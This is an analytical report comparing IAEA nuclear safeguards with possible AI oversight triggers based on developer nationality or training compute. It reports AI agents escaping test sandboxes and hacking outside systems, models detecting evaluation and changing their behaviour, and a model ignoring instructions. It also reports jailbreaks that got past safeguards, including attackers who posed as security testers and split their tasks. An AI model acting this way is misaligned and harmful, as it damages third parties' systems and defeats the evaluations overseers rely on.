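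Bookkeeping works well for this factory. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and inspectors investigate whenever more than 3.3 kg appears to be missing, they would raise a false alarm in about 5% of years when nothing was taken, and would notice the loss of 8 kg about 99% of the time.

Plutonium accounting works badly for a factory ten times the size. The standard error grows to 20 kg, and inspectors have to raise the alarm level to 33 kg to keep false alarms at 5%. They would then detect the theft of 8 kg, enough plutonium for a bomb, only about 11% of the time, because a loss that small could be ordinary measurement error.

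The limit on inspections does not grow in proportion to the amount of plutonium either. For factories like these, the standard terms allow up to 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The limit is 600 days for the small factory and about 1,900 for the large one, so ten times as much plutonium allows only about three times as much inspection. Large plants need more frequent measurement and more surveillance to compensate. A fixed threshold is hard to police at an industrial scale, even for a material that inspectors can weigh.

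### Four gaps

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. All three are generally thought to have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it. Their safeguards agreements, which foreign suppliers often insisted on, cover only specified reactors, equipment or material. The IAEA can check that nobody misuses those items, but it has no right to inspect the rest of each country's nuclear work.

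**Withdrawal.** A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two further sites, expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but they could not force North Korea to stay in the treaty.

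Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years, in buildings they had not entered. The agreement legally covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not, but on routine inspections the IAEA could go only to points agreed with the government. It could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and had little information about where to look.

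The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five weapon states to accept safeguards, though all five have made voluntary offers. Each state lists civilian sites, and the IAEA selects some to inspect. At those sites, it checks only whether the state has withdrawn material from safeguards without following the agreed procedure. The countries with the most experience of making nuclear weapons therefore get the lightest inspection.

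The first and last of these gaps come from the nationality layer, because status under the treaty leaves some states with advanced nuclear programmes outside compulsory safeguards. Both layers applied to Iraq on paper, but the IAEA didn't know about the material. A better trigger would not have helped unless inspectors also had a way to find what Iraq was hiding.

States without nuclear weapons can also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. They must agree the arrangements with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total amount involved. But the IAEA has no power to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it. An AI law with a broad exemption for defence projects would create a similar gap in oversight.

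### The Additional Protocol

Until Iraq's secret programme was discovered, IAEA inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was. The discovery led them to try to establish whether the declaration was complete as well. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, and write that they altered the "verification philosophy".

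Some of the changes needed no new treaty. Since 1992, the IAEA has asked states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before the facility received nuclear material. A similar change for AI would require a developer to report a large training run when it orders the computing power, rather than shortly before the run starts.

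Other changes needed new legal powers, so the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, exempt material, certain nuclear waste, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at short notice, including ones where the state has declared no nuclear material. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away.

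If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. After it reaches this conclusion, inspectors can do fewer routine checks at some of the state's facilities, so a government that reveals more about its nuclear industry may be inspected less.

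The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with any safeguards agreement. But the countries that most need closer scrutiny can still refuse it. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* records that Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in.

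The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium. Just before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. That would contain around 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The same month, the Board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that it brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

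By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, and the enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA admitted that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

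Iran and Western governments disagree about who is to blame for inspectors' lack of access. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that in September 2026 Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuous attack. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

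The bombing clearly explains why the visit planned for 13 June 2025 did not happen. It explains the 17 months without access less well, although a government under attack may reasonably fear that information about its surviving sites will reach its enemies. The IAEA's standard terms allow a state to limit access in unusual circumstances, but the state must promptly make arrangements that let the agency do its job in some other way. Iran and the IAEA have not managed to make such arrangements for the bombed sites.

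Both layers of the trigger worked in Iran's case. Iran was legally subject to full safeguards, and its material was far above every threshold. Inspectors had measured the stock, but they lost track of it because they could no longer get in.

### The quarrel over fairness

States without nuclear weapons accepted unequal treatment as part of a bargain. In return for giving up the bomb and admitting inspectors, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five weapon states still have their weapons, and many other members think the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

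According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected in 1967, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished, to safeguards that would bind only countries like themselves. They worried partly that inspections might slow their nuclear industries or expose trade secrets, while American competitors faced neither risk. The United States responded by offering to accept safeguards voluntarily, under an agreement that took effect in 1980. The offer reduced the commercial concern but left the inequality in place, because the United States could still decide which sites were eligible for inspection.

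Treating the two classes of country differently has a reasonable defence. Safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material to weapons, and a country that may lawfully have weapons has much less reason to hide it. Any later cut-off date would also have rewarded countries for testing a bomb. These arguments explain why the treaty set its cut-off at 1967, but they do not justify keeping the distinction forever, and the disarmament promise was supposed to make it temporary.

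The treatment of India made the dispute worse. In 2005 India and the United States agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power, and India asked the IAEA to safeguard its civilian facilities. The IAEA (2008) negotiated an agreement of the narrower type, which covers listed items and excludes the military programme. That September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporting countries, exempted India from its rule against selling reactors and fuel to states without comprehensive safeguards.

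Supporters argued that the deal would put more Indian reactors under inspection, and that India had a good record of not passing its nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that India had received the main commercial benefit of the treaty without joining it, while countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up their nuclear ambitions to get the same benefit. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not receive one. The suppliers could have set conditions that any country could meet, such as placing a certain number of reactors under safeguards and halting nuclear tests. Instead they exempted India by name, which made the decision look like favouritism.

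### The state-level concept

Another argument was about how to treat states within the non-weapon class. Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA developed a set of standard checks for each type of facility, based on the quantity and type of material there. The agency assumed that any state might have the hidden means to turn its material into a bomb. A plant in Canada would therefore have received much the same checks as an identical plant in Iran.

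The IAEA later moved to what it calls the state-level concept, in which it considers a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole. Analysts work out the plausible routes by which the state could obtain a significant quantity of material, such as taking used fuel from a reactor and secretly extracting the plutonium. They then plan inspections to detect steps along those routes. The IAEA lists six factors that may also influence the plan:

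- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusions the IAEA has drawn so far
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national system for tracking nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use certain methods there, such as short-notice inspections
- how well the state cooperates, for example by filing reports on time
- the IAEA's past experience of inspecting the country

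When the IAEA set out to extend this approach to every state, Russia and several other countries objected. They saw it as a move from judging material to judging countries. They feared that if inspectors could treat identical plants differently, political reputation or tips from Western intelligence agencies would influence the result.

The IAEA answered in reports to its Board in 2013 and 2014. It said the concept gave neither the agency nor states any new rights or obligations, and would apply to every state with a safeguards agreement. It also said that the six factors were a complete list and that staff would assess them objectively from facts. The analysis of possible routes would consider only what was technically possible, not whether the government wanted a bomb.

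The IAEA has the stronger legal argument. Its standard terms of 1972 already listed six factors for inspectors to consider when deciding how often to visit a state, including the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, the promptness of its reports and the nature of its nuclear industry. None of the six is a country's name, alliances or form of government, and a state can improve its position on several of them by cooperating more.

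The critics were still right that the approach relies on judgement, since two honest analysts could disagree about how well a country cooperates. The plan for each state is also an internal IAEA document, so a government that suspects unfair treatment cannot easily compare its plan with another country's. An AI regulator that gave trustworthy developers lighter inspections would face the same complaint, and could answer part of it by publishing its criteria and showing each developer its own assessment.

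### How far does the analogy with AI go?

The material balance works because plutonium cannot be copied. If a thief takes 8 kg, the plant has 8 kg less, and accurate enough measurements will reveal the loss. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an AI material balance would show nothing missing. Inspectors would have to look for signs of copying, such as unusual network traffic.

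AI capabilities also have no agreed unit of measurement. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the figure for a significant quantity has hardly had to change in decades. Nobody knows how many training operations it takes to produce a model that can help design a pathogen, and the number falls as methods improve. A compute threshold is therefore more like a guess about how much ore someone must mine to make a weapon than like a significant quantity.

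A finished model can become more dangerous with very little further work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Modifications like this fall far below any compute threshold. People can also download openly published models and run smaller ones on their own computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. Low-enriched uranium is much easier to control, because turning it into weapons material takes an enrichment plant.

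Testing a model is also difficult because recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem. A nuclear plant operator can deceive inspectors with dummy fuel rods, but the uranium itself gives the same reading whether or not anyone is checking.

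The strongest argument for comparing AI oversight to nuclear safeguards concerns the training equipment rather than the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training is physical, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the largest run possible in 2030 would use tens of millions of advanced chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Only a handful of companies could afford it. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

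Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate items, like sealed fuel rods, so inspectors can count them and the count should match the records exactly, with no powder stuck in pipes to explain a shortfall. Chips can still go missing. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a smuggling network that, according to Gomes, had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in eight months. Technical checks on chips and data centres might make smuggling harder, and Belfield also proposes an international agency to oversee them.

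Belfield acknowledges that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. It would be much weaker if better algorithms cut the amount required, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, gives some reason to doubt that this need will last. According to Gomes, DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled leading models at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chips.

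Even if Belfield is right about training, the physical equipment matters mainly while a company is making a new model. A data centre is a little like an enrichment plant in that inspectors can find, enter and monitor it. But a data centre needs to produce a dangerous model only once, whereas an enrichment plant has to process more uranium for each additional bomb. Counting the chips would not tell inspectors whether the weights had already been taken elsewhere.

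## Which dangerous projects would each approach miss?

In a hypothetical country, developers carry out 100 large training runs in a year, all within the government's legal reach. Ten of the runs are dangerous. Foreigners carry out 30 of the 100, including three of the dangerous ones. A nationality trigger flags all 30 foreign runs but misses the other seven dangerous runs. A compute trigger flags the 20 largest runs, which include eight of the dangerous ones, and misses two.

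| Trigger | Runs flagged | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | Share of flagged runs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 30 | 3 | 7 | 10% |
| Compute | 20 | 8 | 2 | 40% |

The nationality trigger does no better in this example than picking 30 runs at random, because one in ten runs is dangerous in both the foreign and domestic groups. The compute trigger does well because most of the dangerous runs are large. Someone who thinks hostile governments are behind most dangerous runs would choose other numbers, so it helps to work out which numbers would change the result.

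### When nationality catches more

Let f be the share of dangerous runs that are foreign, e the share of those foreign runs whose developers hide their origin, and r the share of all dangerous runs that the compute trigger catches.

- The nationality trigger catches f × (1 − e).
- The compute trigger catches r.

In the example, f is 0.3, e is 0 and r is 0.8. If one of the three foreign developers had used a local company to hide its nationality, e would be 1/3, and the nationality trigger would catch only 20% of the dangerous runs.

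A nationality trigger therefore catches more of the dangerous projects than a compute trigger only if the foreign share, f, is greater than r ÷ (1 − e). The table shows how large that share has to be.

| Compute trigger catches | Nobody hides | A quarter hide | Half hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Above 80% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50% | Above 50% | Above 67% | Impossible |
| 30% | Above 30% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
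| 10% | Above 10% | Above 13% | Above 20% |

The nationality trigger would catch as many dangerous runs as the compute trigger only if a foreign run were more than nine times as likely to be dangerous as a domestic one. If six of the ten dangerous runs were foreign, a foreign run would be 3.5 times as likely to be dangerous, but the nationality trigger would still catch only six, compared with eight for the compute trigger.

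Counting runs treats them all as equally harmful, but a hostile government might do far more damage with a model than a careless company would. Suppose each dangerous foreign run would do ten times as much harm as a dangerous domestic one. The three foreign runs would then account for 30 of the 37 units of harm, so the nationality trigger would catch the runs responsible for 81% of the harm. The compute trigger's share would be 95% if the two runs it missed were domestic, but only 46% if they were foreign. A nationality trigger is therefore most useful against a hostile state that can do great harm with a small training run.

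A trigger limited to a few countries, like the one in the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, flags fewer harmless foreigners. But it catches only the dangerous runs from those countries, so f is smaller.

### Accidents and loss of control

Nobody seems to have measured f, e or r for real AI projects. There is some evidence on who causes accidents, mostly from 2026, when AI agents from four American companies broke into other people's computer systems. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

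Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the setting was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

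OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Meta confirmed a break-in during testing in August, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

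A trigger based on the developer's nationality would have missed all four companies in the United States. A compute trigger would probably have covered them all, since each trains models at or near the frontier, but being covered would not necessarily have prevented anything. California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026 and presumably applied to at least some of these developers, but it mostly requires paperwork.

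These cases do not show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. American companies have the most capable models, and some publish their failures. Security researchers have also described an agent based on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaping its test environment. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The accidents seem to come from capable agents and faulty test setups, both of which exist in several countries.

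The share of accidents within a government's reach that involve foreign developers depends largely on who trains models in that country. It is probably low in the United States, where domestic companies carry out most of the largest training runs. It could be high in Malaysia or Singapore, whose data centres serve many foreign customers. A nationality trigger might catch most of the dangerous runs in those two countries, but only by flagging most large runs, whether dangerous or not.

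### Deliberate misuse

Foreign governments do misuse AI. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the accounts for mundane tasks, such as translating documents, looking up public information and finding mistakes in code.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was testing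 defences for a security company. Claude made some things up, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The Chinese hackers used a model trained by Anthropic, an American company, so a nationality trigger on training would have missed their campaign. A compute trigger would have brought the model under oversight, but catching the hackers still depended on Anthropic monitoring how customers used it. A nationality trigger on access, like the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Claude models, at least targets foreign users like these hackers.

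An access rule can miss the people it targets because they already lie about where they are. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the hackers had presumably hidden their location before they started. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had also used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

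For espionage, foreigners' share of dangerous cases (f) and the fraction of those cases in which they hide their origin (e) may therefore both be high. If foreigners were behind 90% of the dangerous cases and hid their origin in 80% of those, a nationality trigger would catch 18% of all dangerous cases. It would catch more if the groups were less careful, or if companies became much better at identifying their customers.

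The public record could overstate or understate f, the foreign share of the problem. American companies look hard for foreign state hackers and publicise the ones they find, which makes the foreign share seem larger, but the most skilled groups may never be found. Some attackers are also domestic. The American soldier who blew up a truck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it, and if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, an American government scientist sent them. Foreign states probably account for most of the sophisticated espionage that American companies uncover, but there is much less reason to think they account for most attempts at mass killing.

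These cases provide little evidence about who trains dangerous models on American soil, which the cloud customer rule of 2024 was meant to help determine. In nearly all the documented foreign misuse, people used, copied or stole from models that someone else had trained. This supports checks on customers and better security for model weights more than special oversight of training runs by foreigners.

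### Dangerous models below the compute threshold

A compute trigger is only as good as r, and r falls whenever a developer can build something dangerous with a small training run. Biology provides the clearest examples. Evo 2, an open model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and has 40 billion parameters. The usual formula puts its training compute at:

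6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 was trained with about a 45th of the compute in the American threshold and less than a quarter of that in the European one. The lower threshold for biological data in Biden's executive order, 10^23 operations, would have covered Evo 2 but missed the first Evo model, which was trained with roughly 2 × 10^22. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models from both generations to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that training compute is a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. These viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Still, someone with the right data could train the published weights further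 at little cost.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, is another way to stay below a threshold. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition to 47%, whereas training it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, raised the score to 72.6%. The smaller model's original training used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the model would have stayed below every general threshold.

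According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of Chinese AI's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. The committees' report is partly an argument for tougher policy, and it is hard to say how much slower Chinese developers would have been without distillation. The R1 experiment does show that the method can work very well.

A model can also perform better after training if the user lets it do more computation on each task. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include this in "non-model gains", improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by writing several answers to each question, combining some of them into better ones, and repeating the process. In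 another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Hackers can make up for a model's low success rate by repeating an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and completed it in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. One success is too few to establish the true rate, and a real company might notice the earlier failed attempts. However, the attempts are cheap. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length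 run of the same attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model got as far on average as Kimi K3.

Tools can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the gains from tools, better prompts and similar additions. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations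 could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26. Goemans and colleagues cite a result from the same research in which specialised data was equivalent to a thousandfold increase, and they worry about what governments could achieve by adding classified data to a model.

These multipliers come from particular tasks and older models, so they do not apply to everything a model does. Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computation can achieve. Many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which a compute threshold would already cover. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things with them.

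The most worrying case is probably GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The gains were large. In a test reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model produced working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, produced 56.

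GLM-5.3 may well have used less compute than the threshold in any American law. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, had 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. If the base model of GLM-5.3 is of similar size, its later training would have had to use nearly 14 times that amount to bring the total to 10^26, but only about half that amount to reach the European threshold. An official who watched only for new initial training runs would have seen nothing between the two versions, which came out two months apart.

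*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* anticipated this problem in early 2025. Regulators had implicitly relied on being able to watch the models of a small group of leading companies. If progress no longer depended on enormous pretraining runs, they would have to watch more companies, and those companies would have more ways to advance. A nationality trigger would not fill this gap inside the United States, since an American start-up can use all these methods.

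### Developers abroad with their own computers

The example of 100 runs left out every developer whom the government cannot reach. Let u be the share of all dangerous runs that take place abroad, on computers the government has no authority over. The shares the triggers catch then become:

- nationality: (1 − u) × f × (1 − e)
- compute: (1 − u) × r

If half of all dangerous runs are out of reach, the nationality trigger in the example catches 15% of all dangerous runs and the compute trigger catches 40%. The compute trigger still catches more, but both triggers miss most dangerous runs. The problem resembles undeclared nuclear work, except that a foreign developer may publish the finished model for anyone to download.

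Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, shows how little either trigger can do about such a developer. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American export rules already restrict it by name. Those rules may have slowed it down or raised its costs, but they did not stop it from training GLM-5.3. They also gave American officials no right to inspect the training run, and a compute trigger would not have done so either.

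Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models. For hacking and some other abilities, testers have estimated how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which are American. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks and identifies the earlier American models closest in overall ability. UK AISI uses 70 short hacking tasks as well as longer simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI assessment, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI.

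| Model | What the testers compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | Overall ability (Digital Watch) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, announced August 2026 | Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, though it may be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The lag also varies with the task. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software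 flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running code of their own choosing on the target, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

Even a nine-month lag would leave little time. If American oversight worked perfectly and every domestic laboratory kept its most dangerous models private, a free Chinese model with similar hacking abilities might still appear within a year. The delay still helps, because defenders can use the private models in the meantime to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws using Mythos Preview.

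Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Better safeguards would have delayed misuse only briefly. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping them from the published weights costs a few thousand dollars of computing, and nobody can recall the copies.

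Independent experiments suggest the abilities are real. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read the files of anyone who opened the page.

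Once a model's weights are public, people of any nationality can misuse them. An American criminal can download GLM-5.3 as easily as a Russian one. An American company can also train it further and sell the result under another name. A trigger based on the company's nationality would miss that product, and so would a compute trigger if the original and further training together used less compute than the threshold. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Lawmakers could make the model's origin a trigger, but a renamed copy may not show where it came from.

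There is still little public evidence of catastrophic harm from these models. By early October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, thinks this lack of evidence weakens the case for banning open models. But over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, which is older and weaker than GLM-5.3. A month is also a short time to trace an attack to a model, particularly one run on a private computer.

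## Which approach can be enforced?

In June 2026, an order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. This is the clearest public case of a company having to enforce a nationality trigger at short notice, although the order covered access to finished models, not training.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

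Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards), and the government heard about it. Officials telephoned Anthropic on 12 June. According to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

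At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often used these letters to control sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

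The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicted Commerce's earlier advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

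On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A French engineer's access to Mythos 5 now depended on whether their employer was approved. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

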